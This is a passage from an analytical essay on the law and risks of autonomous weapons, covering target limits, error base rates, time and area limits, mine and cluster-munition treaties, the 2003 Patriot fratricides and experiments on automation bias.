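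The same arithmetic shows how much the restriction to military objectives by nature can reduce wrong strikes. Suppose the profile instead described an ordinary lorry that both the army and local businesses drive. The weapon would then strike 90% of the army's lorries and 90% of the civilian ones. With ten army lorries and 200 civilian ones, it would hit 9 and 180, so 95% of its strikes would be wrong, against 31% for tanks in the same traffic. Article 36 notes more generally that limiting the types of target can reduce the range of unintended objects that fall within a profile. But how well a target limit can protect civilians depends on the surroundings in which the weapon is used.

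According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics' core objection is to autonomous weapons themselves, which they think cannot, for technical reasons, reliably tell lawful from unlawful targets. The invented example complicates this common criticism. The weapon's technical performance never changes, but whether anyone could defend using it depends on the road, so the commander who chooses the road is responsible for much of the difference.

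It is less clear how many wrong strikes the law tolerates. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Even on the quietest road, the weapon would hit a civilian vehicle on roughly one mission in five, so using it there might count as indiscriminate. But pilots and gun crews also misidentify vehicles, and their attacks are not all considered indiscriminate. A fairer test would compare the weapon with the alternatives available in the same place, but this would require error rates for both.

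The example also assumes that every civilian vehicle faces the same 2% risk, but real errors may be concentrated in certain types of vehicle. A 2% average could mean that the software ignores almost every car and strikes one model of tractor nearly every time. The average would then badly understate the risk in farming country at harvest, and only testing with that tractor would reveal the problem.

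### Decoys, disguise and bad data

Measured error rates for weapons in service are hard to find in public. IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" for the Harpy, but that is not an error rate, and Weiss's 2019 statement that flight tests had proved the SPICE-250's recognition robust comes from the seller. He told C4ISRNET that recognition becomes more robust the better the data represent the real target, and that the software must adapt faster than the enemy can conceal its forces or change their appearance. A profile built from pictures of uncovered tanks may therefore fit poorly once crews have covered their tanks with branches and steel cages.

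The ICRC expects autonomous weapons to be less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy will try to hack, deceive or obstruct them. Older guided weapons already have this problem, since false satellite signals can mislead a GPS-guided bomb and smoke can block a laser. Deceiving an autonomous weapon may affect its choice of target as well as its aim. The ICRC therefore wants users to understand what the sensors measure, and whether darkness, weather or countermeasures would change the result.

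Camouflaging tanks can raise the share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles. In the invented example with 200 civilian vehicles, if camouflage halves the share of tanks that the weapon recognises, from 90% to 45%, the weapon hits 4.5 tanks and still hits four civilian vehicles. The share of wrong strikes rises from 31% to 47%. The commander may then be tempted to accept looser matches, which would put more civilian vehicles at risk. A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, wastes a munition, and if it stands beside a house, it draws the warhead there.

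In early 2026, during a dispute with the US government over the terms of use of his company's models, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). This is an informed opinion, not a test result, and it concerns large general-purpose models, which have improved since. It is little evidence of how reliable a small program trained to recognise a few vehicles would be.

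### Weapons that people trigger

A soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds. According to Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), the law protects fighters who are in the enemy's power, who are defenceless because they are unconscious, shipwrecked, wounded or sick, or who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender.

There is no agreed signal for surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to aim it and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy for medical help. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting can depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected from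 attack, but one who steals them to help the other side loses that protection during the theft.

Keeping civilians out of the area would fix the traffic example but not this problem. In a trench with no civilians for miles, every soldier may be a lawful target when the weapon's user makes the assessment at noon, but half of them may be wounded or surrendering ten minutes later.

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a person who "is recognized", or should be recognised in the circumstances, as out of the fight. Gunners who shell a trench from ten kilometres away cannot see raised hands, and they do not break the law merely because a shell hits someone who has just surrendered. Their fire is not aimed at individuals, but a weapon that selects human figures one at a time, for an hour after activation, may strike a man with his hands up because it has detected a human figure. If its user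 knew beforehand that it could not recognise surrender, it is hard to argue that the circumstances excuse the failure to do so. The ICRC adds that using many such weapons at once could violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors.

The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, which is weaker than claiming that they can never be lawful. This conclusion is partly a judgement about machine perception, and a weapon that reliably recognised surrender and injury would weaken it. Article 36 considers it an affront to human dignity to reduce people to objects for a weapon to sense, and better recognition would not meet that objection. It also fears that software trained on biased data would endanger some groups more than others, and does not think that checking the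 data would be enough.

The ICRC also says that police could acquire weapons that armies had developed, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could acquire these weapons too.

Treaties have often protected people more strictly than objects. States restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996. Most then decided that restrictions were not enough for mines set off by a person and banned them in 1997, but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The Convention on Cluster Munitions similarly exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and engage "a single target object". The ICRC argues from this history that a ban on anti-personnel weapons need not stop the development of similar weapons against equipment. The comparison with mines is imperfect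 because a mine cannot identify who steps on it and may lie in the ground for decades, while a munition with a camera might fly for forty minutes.

### What an army would give up

Both limits would forbid autonomous weapons from making some attacks that are lawful today. A hotel full of enemy troops and a bridge that the enemy is about to cross can be military objectives, but neither is one by nature. Forbidding autonomous attacks on these two would hinder an army little, because they stay in place and a person can assess them and send an ordinary guided weapon. The restriction would matter more for targets that move, such as a requisitioned lorry bringing ammunition forward. A pilot could still attack the lorry with a remotely controlled drone, unless the enemy is jamming the radio link. Jamming is one of the reasons to want an autonomous weapon, so the restriction would apply in a situation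 where an army may have no good substitute.

An enemy could exploit this restriction by moving troops and supplies in civilian vehicles. It already has some reason to do so, since any attacker who respects the law must hesitate before firing at what looks like a civilian lorry. An autonomous weapon with a profile for such lorries would fire without that hesitation, but it would probably hit civilians driving similar lorries. A stronger objection is that some equipment is hard to classify. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to it, or a shop-bought drone carrying a grenade, is arguably a weapon and so military by nature, yet most of the features a sensor can measure are civilian. A treaty would have to settle such cases, because the ICRC's one-sentence restriction does not.

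The ban on weapons triggered by the presence of people could also make some positions harder to defend. It would still allow systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, because people do not trigger them. But suppose a small garrison expects an infantry assault at night. It has fenced off the ground in front of it and wants a gun that fires by itself at anyone who crosses. Under the ban, the gun could detect and track the attackers, but a soldier would have to decide whether to fire, much as the mine ban does not cover mines that a person detonates by command. The soldier may be too slow if hundreds attack at once, and cannot fire the gun if the cable to it is cut.

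A gun guarding a fenced perimeter is the hardest case for the ban, since the fence keeps civilians out and the defenders know the terrain. But attackers may still surrender or fall wounded in front of the gun, and an exception for defended perimeters would leave states arguing over what counts as one. The ICRC prefers a clear rule agreed before such weapons spread, and cites blinding lasers, which states banned before anyone used them in battle. It also concedes that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do, and the same reluctance could defeat this ban.

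### Why the limit does less for proportionality

Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, helps a commander judge distinction, which is whether the weapon will hit something military. But a target profile describes only the target, not its surroundings, so a tank beside a clinic matches as well as a tank in a desert. Proportionality also depends on who else the strike would harm and what military advantage it would gain.

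The traffic example leaves out this harm. It counts the nine tanks in each row as correct strikes, although each tank might have had a bus beside it.

Limiting the targets makes the expected military advantage somewhat easier to judge, because a radar or a tank is more reliably useful to the enemy than a lorry. But the ICRC points out that the advantage from destroying identical objects changes with the wider battle. If an army releases loitering munitions against several radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the army may judge the value of each strike in the light of the whole attack. If the strikes are not connected in this way, the army has to justify the civilian harm from each one separately.

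The type of target affects the risk to civilians mainly because some types tend to be farther from civilians than others. A missile far out at sea has no civilians near it, but an air-defence radar may stand next to a block of flats, and a strike in a city may also cut off water or electricity to people streets away. Besides limiting targets, the ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and would limit the area and duration of their use and the number of strikes.

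## What do limits on area, time and number of strikes achieve?

A commander's assessment of a place starts to go out of date as soon as the weapon is active. At the roadside, a bus arrived within twenty-five minutes. The ICRC expects such changes to become more likely and larger as the area grows, the operation lengthens and the surroundings become less stable, especially in or near cities. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, describes the weapon as sensing, analysing and applying force in an "envelope" of time and space "without human engagement". Limits on area and duration shrink this envelope. A limit on the number of strikes caps the damage the weapon can do inside the envelope without changing its size.

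### How soon does a civilian vehicle turn up?

Suppose a commander checks a stretch of countryside and finds no civilian vehicles there. From then on, they enter at an average rate of 0.05 per square kilometre per hour. This rate is invented. Multiplying it by the area and the number of hours gives the expected number of entries. If vehicles arrive independently of one another, the chance that at least one enters is

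1 − exp(−0.05 × area × hours),

where exp is the exponential function. The second row of the table describes the box and the search time of the roadside munition.

| Area | Duration | Expected entries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km² | 30 minutes | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 8 km² | 40 minutes | 0.27 | about 23% |
| 4 km² | 6 hours | 1.2 | about 70% |
| 4 km² | 24 hours | 4.8 | about 99% |

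In this formula, only the product of area and time matters, so halving the area helps as much as halving the mission's duration. The formula does not include the number of strikes.

Suppose the weapon encounters every vehicle that enters the area and, like the one in the traffic example, strikes 2% of the civilian ones. Over four square kilometres, the chance that it strikes at least one civilian vehicle is about 0.2% in half an hour and 2.4% in six hours. These figures, like those in the traffic example, leave out civilians near a tank that the weapon strikes.

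The model simplifies a good deal. Real traffic comes in bunches, since families fleeing a village tend to leave together. The rate also changes with curfews, market days and the fighting itself, which can empty a road or fill it with refugees. The number of vehicles that enter depends less on the size of the area than on the roads that cross its boundary, so a box over a junction would get far more traffic than a box of the same size over a marsh. The model also leaves out how long each vehicle stays. The percentages are useful for comparing missions in the same place, but a commander could not rely on them as forecasts.

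If enemy armour and civilians both enter the area at a steady rate, cutting the mission from six hours to half an hour removes eleven-twelfths of the expected civilian entries and of the expected targets, so the share of strikes that are wrong stays the same. A time limit lowers that share when the commander knows something that will soon stop being true, such as that six armoured vehicles are currently under the trees. The munition would probably find them in its first few minutes, and searching longer would mostly add risk.

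For a weapon that waits for targets, the main benefit of a short time limit is that someone has to decide again whether to use it. Twelve half-hour missions cover the same time as one six-hour mission, and just as many cars drive into the area. But before each half-hour mission, the commander can check the road and hold the weapon back if a car is there. This benefit disappears if the commander renews missions routinely without checking.

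### Fences, timers and counters

A weapon fixed to the ground can strike only as far as its gun or missile reaches. A weapon that flies or drives needs a geofence, a boundary stored as a set of coordinates. The weapon keeps comparing its position with the boundary, and turns back or holds fire if it is outside. Its camera may still detect a vehicle beyond the boundary, so the software must also estimate where the target is. Fragments from the warhead can cross the boundary too. The commander therefore has to draw the boundary some way inside the area that someone has checked.

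A geofence is only as accurate as the weapon's estimate of its own position. Most such weapons would get their position from satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam. The weapon can then fall back on inertial navigation, which works out the position from measurements of the weapon's movement, but small errors in those measurements accumulate. If the accelerometer has a constant, uncorrected error *a*, the position is wrong by about ½*at*² after time *t*. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, roughly a thousandth of gravity, puts the weapon 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. Better instruments drift far less, and a camera that recognises landmarks can correct the drift.

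False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming, because the weapon may not detect them. It could be circling over a village outside its permitted area while its navigation system places it inside. A cautious design would end the mission whenever two sources of position disagreed. Where jamming is constant, this would make the weapon useless much of the time, and its users would have a reason to relax the setting.

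Fuel or battery life limits how long a loitering munition can search, and a timer can set a shorter limit. Even a cheap clock drifts very little in forty minutes, so the timer is more likely to fail by starting at the wrong moment or mishandling an interruption. For example, if a brief loss of power resets the timer to zero, the munition starts another full search period that nobody authorised.

The weapon must also be destroyed or disabled when the time is up. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the CCW's amended protocol on mines, defines three mechanisms. Self-destruction destroys the munition, and self-neutralisation makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation also makes it inoperable, but by irreversibly exhausting an essential component such as a battery. Self-deactivation is a good backup because a battery runs down even if everything else has failed, but it leaves explosives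 on the ground. Self-destruction leaves less behind, but a munition that destroys itself in the air must do so where it will cause no harm.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS asked states to ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism, so a state could rely on a person's command to stop the weapon. If no one can intervene, the ICRC wants an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup. A weapon with a timer could still strike a bus that arrives before the timer expires, and the ICRC warns that having such a mechanism does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions.

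A limit on the number of strikes is simplest for a munition with a single warhead, which can strike only once. A gun or drone that can strike repeatedly needs a counter, and its designers have to decide whether to count shots or targets. Limiting the strikes of each weapon does not limit the total for the operation, since fifty single-warhead munitions can make fifty strikes. To share a limit, the munitions would have to exchange messages, and jamming could leave some of them working from an old count.

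On the busiest road in the traffic example, the weapon struck 49 vehicles on average, of which 40 were civilian. A cap of three strikes would prevent most of this harm, but it wouldn't make any single strike more likely to hit the right target. On average, more than two of the three strikes would still hit civilian vehicles. A cap is most valuable against repeated errors, such as software mistaking one model of tractor for a tank, because it gives people a chance to discover the mistake before the weapon hits every such tractor.

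### What counts as one attack?

The duties to verify targets, weigh civilian harm and cancel unlawful strikes apply to each "attack". The work they require of an autonomous weapon's user therefore depends on how much the weapon may do within a single attack. *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (Kwik, 2024) argues that people who disagree about whether autonomous weapons are lawful often mean different things by "attack". The law rules the weapons out if each shot is an attack, because a person would have to assess every shot, but it permits extensive activity after one decision if each activation is an attack.

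The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) illustrates Kwik's proposal with a commander who activates a weapon at noon against a tank platoon. The weapon fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock, it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. There are thirteen attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik groups strikes that are close together in time and space and counts five attacks, probably because the platoon forms one group while the other four tanks stood on separate routes.

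Whether a mission counts as one attack or several affects how a commander weighs civilian harm. A weapon might patrol a supply route for a week and strike ten tanks, one of them beside a full bus. If the whole week is one attack, the commander makes one assessment at the start and compares the total expected harm with the total advantage, so the nine strikes on isolated tanks can help to justify the tenth. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander makes ten assessments, and the advantage of destroying the tank beside the bus has to justify the expected harm to the passengers.

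The ICRC counts a separate attack each time the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, however many shots it fires. It holds that all these attacks begin when a person activates the weapon, and points out that the amended mines protocol similarly applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. On this view, a commander whose weapon will make ten attacks launches them all at once and has to assess them all in advance. A longer mission then makes the legal assessment harder, because the commander has more to foresee.

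This means, awkwardly, that an attack on a tank could begin days before the tank reaches the area. But it stops a commander from avoiding an assessment by activating the weapon early. Kwik's grouping fits better with how armies plan a strike on a platoon, and he also uses it to decide how often the duties to verify and to cancel arise during a mission. Its weakness is that someone must still decide how close in time and space is close enough.

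The difference matters less for the week-long patrol, because Kwik also rejects treating one activation as one attack, and strikes days and kilometres apart could hardly form one group. The ICRC lets an army judge the advantage of coordinated strikes in the light of an attack "as a whole", but says this whole must still be "a finite event with defined limits". The amended mines protocol similarly bars an army from treating several clearly separate military objectives in a populated area as a single one, so it could not mine a whole town because there was a barracks at one end and a depot at the other.

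### The numbers in earlier treaties

Since 1907, states have set time limits for weapons that act without their user. The Hague convention on submarine mines forbids laying drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them". This restricts only how long a drifting mine can remain dangerous once nobody controls it. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. For mines that stay anchored, states promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time".

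The convention had large gaps. States without suitable mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline, and the rules applied only if every state fighting in the war had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty, finds that the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since. The convention also covers only mines that go off when a ship touches them, while modern influence mines react to a ship without contact. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law.

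The amended mines protocol of 1996 added a backup to the 30-day self-destruction rule for anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance. Up to 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, but no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 out of 10,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup must therefore disable at least 990 of them.

Mines laid by hand don't need these mechanisms if soldiers monitor the area and a fence or other barrier keeps civilians out, so a controlled area can replace a time limit. The protocol also lets soldiers use certain directional mines without the fence for up to 72 hours if their unit is close by and keeps civilians away. But scattered anti-vehicle mines must self-destruct or self-neutralise only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no limit on how often these mechanisms may fail. States later tried to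 agree on the "active life" of such mines but had found no possible consensus in 2006, according to a coordinator's report published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office.

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to engage a single target, weighs more than four kilograms, and has an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. Unlike the mines protocol, the convention sets no maximum failure rate.

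### When self-destruction fails

The M85, a small submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, is one reason to be wary of claimed failure rates. Its makers and several states claimed that fewer than 1% failed, and many considered it the best available. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had hit with the weapon in 2006. At the three sites with enough data for firm conclusions, 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% of the submunitions had failed to explode. These rates would have been higher if they had included cases in which a whole container had failed to open properly.

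The M85 submunition arms itself in flight as it spins and a ribbon unfurls, which lets a slide move into place. Only then can it explode, either on impact or, if the impact fuse fails, through a delayed self-destruct mechanism. King and colleagues found submunitions that had been damaged on leaving the shell, and others whose ribbon had torn off or never deployed. If the slide did not move, neither the impact fuse nor its backup could work.

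Tests had not revealed how serious this was. Testers usually fired the M85 onto hard ground, where the impact fuse worked well, so the self-destruct mechanism was rarely needed. Old stocks, rough handling, soft ground and the faster spin from a stronger firing charge can raise the failure rate in war. King and colleagues concluded that nobody could accurately check whether a submunition met a legal limit on failures.

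Similar but weaker evidence exists for mines. POGO's *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, from an American watchdog group, reports that about twelve of the 118,000 self-destructing mines used in the 1991 Gulf War should have failed, but a clearance contractor reported finding 1,977 in just one of Kuwait's seven sectors. These figures come from GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, which called the effect of the self-destructing mines unknown. The US Defense Department does not support the figures and complained of factual inaccuracies in the draft of the GAO report.

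The M85's failure rate is a poor guide to that of an autonomous weapon. The M85 is a mechanical device weighing a few hundred grams, and King and colleagues explicitly excluded larger submunitions that seek their own targets. A loitering munition with an electronic timer may be much more reliable. But two of their findings also apply to autonomous weapons. First, a backup adds little if the same fault can disable both it and the main mechanism, so the timer that ends a search should not depend on the computer that runs the search. Second, testers have to make the main mechanism fail to find out whether the backup works.

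The number of weapons used also matters, because even a low failure rate can leave many duds. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which reissued the M85 study, calculates that a 1% failure rate would still have left about 40,000 unexploded submunitions in southern Lebanon. It also calculates that, at a 10% failure rate, 500 missiles with one warhead each would leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles carrying 950 submunitions each would leave 47,500. Cheap autonomous drones used in large numbers would raise the same problem. A limit on each drone's flight time would not solve it, but a cap on how many an army releases at once would help more.

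The treaties suggest that states can agree on numerical limits when they are considering a specific weapon. They also suggest that a time limit may not be enough, since the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines covers even those that destroy themselves. The United States still considers self-destructing mines acceptable to supply. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) reports that the United States announced two transfers of these mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and describes Ukraine's acquisition of them as a serious violation of the ban, which Ukraine had joined.

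### Arbitrary numbers, lost targets and long patrols

No legal principle determines whether a munition should be allowed to search for forty minutes or fifty, and a single number for all weapons would be too strict in some places and too lax in others. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS avoided this problem by giving no figures for its limits. That leaves room for judgement, but a state could satisfy the wording with a search area the size of a province and a time limit of a month. Fixed numbers are cruder but easier to apply, particularly if an inspector can check them by examining the weapon. For example, anyone can count submunitions and weigh one, whereas a failure rate in combat is very hard to establish.

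Shorter missions also have a military disadvantage. A radar crew that knows how long a radar-hunting munition can stay overhead may switch off its radar and wait for the munition to leave, so a munition that can circle all day keeps the radar silent for longer. The attacker could make a fresh assessment and send a replacement after each short mission, but this would use more munitions and leave gaps between missions. When the ICRC recommended limits in 2021 in *Autonomous weapons*, it answered such concerns by observing that its proposals were in line with current military practice. That reply has become weaker, because the ICRC now reports that armed forces are developing offensive loitering munitions and widening the range of targets and situations in which they use autonomous weapons. It is still a good reply for defensive guns on ships and bases, which need little area and only seconds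 for each engagement.

The case against tight limits is strongest at sea. An uncrewed vessel hunting submarines may need to search a thousand square kilometres, where few civilian craft could be mistaken for its target. Suppose such craft enter at a rate, also invented, of 0.00001 per square kilometre per hour. The chance of at least one entering during a ten-hour search is then 10%, the same as for half an hour over four square kilometres of countryside, although the product of area and time is 5,000 times as large. A limit designed for a road would be far too tight here. But over three weeks in the same waters, the expected number of entries is five, so an open-ended mission is not safe even where such craft are rare.

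A long patrol may also continue after the reason for it has ended. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire in the second week, a vessel out of radio contact could still sink a submarine in the third, even if it identifies the submarine perfectly. The Hague rule for drifting mines offers a possible compromise, because its one-hour limit starts only when control ends. A navy could let the vessel search for weeks but require it to stop attacking a fixed time after its last contact with a commander. It could then keep tracking submarines but would have to make contact again before attacking. The vessel would miss some targets as a result, since radio works badly under water and surfacing may reveal its position.

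## Can a supervisor understand what the weapon is doing and stop it in time?

Limits on area and time help a commander predict what an autonomous weapon will encounter, and a supervisor who stays in contact with the weapon can respond to what happens. To call off the roadside munition in time to spare the bus, a supervisor would have needed current information, a display that made it understandable, time to think, a working two-way radio link, and authority to abort without asking a superior. If any one of these had been missing, the munition would probably have struck anyway.

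### Seeing the bus and understanding it

The engineer Mica Endsley defined situational awareness in 1988 as having three levels, and the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses her definition. The levels are perceiving what is in the area, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future. At the roadside, the supervisor would first have to notice a long vehicle behind the armoured one, then recognise that it is a bus with passengers and has stopped because the road is blocked, and finally predict that it will still be there when the munition arrives. A supervisor who expected the bus to turn round in time might see and understand everything on the screen and still let the strike go ahead.

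The supervisor needs the same kind of knowledge about the weapon, such as which object it has picked, what mode it is in and what it will do next. A video feed helps mostly with the first level. The engineer Mary Cummings describes a fuller display for controllers of the Tactical Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that can change targets in flight. One screen maps every missile and target. A time bar for each missile shows its time of impact and remaining fuel, so the controller can see which missile needs a decision first.

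The weapon must also be physically able to carry out an abort command. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor missile in flight. A loitering munition that is already diving needs enough height to pull out, and somewhere harmless to go afterwards. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can supervise the munition, so its designers must decide beforehand whether it carries on or stops.

### Approval and veto

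In military jargon, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for them to approve each strike, and "on the loop" if it strikes unless they object. Only weapons that strike without approval are autonomous in the sense used here.

Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* uses a ten-step scale of automation. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At step six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. An alert operator with one target on the screen may notice little difference. But if the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while one subject to veto shoots. Requiring approval is therefore safer when the possible target is a bus on a road, but a warship's crew could be killed if its defences wait for approval during a missile attack.

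The Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on the system since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and when it entered service in 1984 the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step themselves.

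Requiring approval does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. An operator who presses "yes" at every prompt adds a short delay and nothing else.

### Twenty-nine seconds

A missile flying at 700 metres per second that a ship detects at 20 kilometres will arrive in about 29 seconds (20,000 ÷ 700). An operator who needs ten seconds to check each track (a moving object that the radar is following) could check two in that time. The defence also needs time to fire and reach the missile, and the last column of the table allows ten seconds for this. All the figures are illustrative.

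| Threat | Time until arrival | Tracks checked | Tracks checked if the defence needs the last ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 700 m/s, detected at 20 km | 29 seconds | 2 | 1 |
| The same missile, detected at 10 km | 14 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| Drone at 50 m/s, detected at 5 km | 100 seconds | 10 | 9 |

If four missiles arrive together in the first case, a lone operator can check only one of them in time. Under a veto system, the weapon fires at the other three unchecked, and under an approval system those three get through. More operators would help only if the system could divide the tracks among them instantly.

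For operations this fast, the National Academies do not expect people on the loop to intervene before an automation error occurs, but think they may be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour from an "outer control loop". On a ship, that means deciding when to turn on the automatic mode and which part of the sky it covers, and turning it off after a mistake. These decisions matter, but they are more like setting limits on area and time than judging each strike.

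The roadside munition is also short of time once it begins its dive. At 50 metres per second from 500 metres away, it hits in ten seconds. If the picture takes a second to reach the supervisor and the command takes a second to return, the supervisor has eight seconds to decide, which is less than one check takes. But the designers could make the munition circle for another thirty seconds after finding a match, while the supervisor looks. This delay matters little against parked vehicles and more against moving ones. A ship cannot gain time in this way, so a rule that suits the munition would not suit the ship.

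### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* says this happened because the jet was mistaken for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation blamed a failed transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The investigation concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules when it fired. People took part in the decision to fire, but they relied on a wrong identification.

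Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the Patriot units in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Some days later, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the Patriot units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

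In Endsley's terms, the director failed to project what the weapon would do next. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that unfair and attributes the recommendation to hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the launch crew may never have known they had engaged an aircraft.

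A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several causes. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Army had also trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriot had to engage only nine enemy ballistic missiles, amid about 41,000 allied flights.

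The last point is another base-rate effect. Those two aircraft accounted for 18% of the eleven engagements American units made. Recognition looks excellent only when the two are compared with all 41,000 flights, a rate of about one in 20,000.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the shootdowns to decisions others had made years earlier. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.) Operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify what it was tracking, but operators' training did not include this warning. Units practised fixed drills and put inexperienced people in key positions. The culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question". In his later paper, Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

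The same war also provides evidence for automation. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles killed anyone or caused damage. A crew working manually might have spared the two aircraft but let some of the missiles through.

### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

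The Patriot crews' trust is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for following it. Accident reports can show that operators trusted a system too much, but not how often this happens, because nobody investigates the cases in which an operator catches the error. Experimenters can measure how often people trust a system too much by giving them bad advice on purpose.

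Cummings and Guerlain tested 64 engineering students, who had to choose which Tomahawk in flight to send to a newly discovered target. After about ninety minutes of training, each student solved one problem with the computer's ranking of the candidate missiles and one without. For half the students, the ranking was wrong because the computer lacked a piece of intelligence that the student had. Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but it had no significant effect on accuracy overall. Those who saw a wrong ranking, however, chose the wrong missile significantly more often than those who saw a correct one. The experiment used printed sketches and only two problems per student, and the participants were choosing a missile, not judging whether a target was lawful. Still, many students who saw a wrong ranking did not use the information they had to correct it.

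In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants did ten more with seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from what was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a middling amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

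The pattern is plausible but weak, since the statistical model explains very little of the variation in who switched. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because a participant who abandons a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well. Most participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially if they don't know that the advice is random.

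*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which they could change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67% of the time in the second, with 423 people online. Rates of correct identification in these cases of disagreement fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

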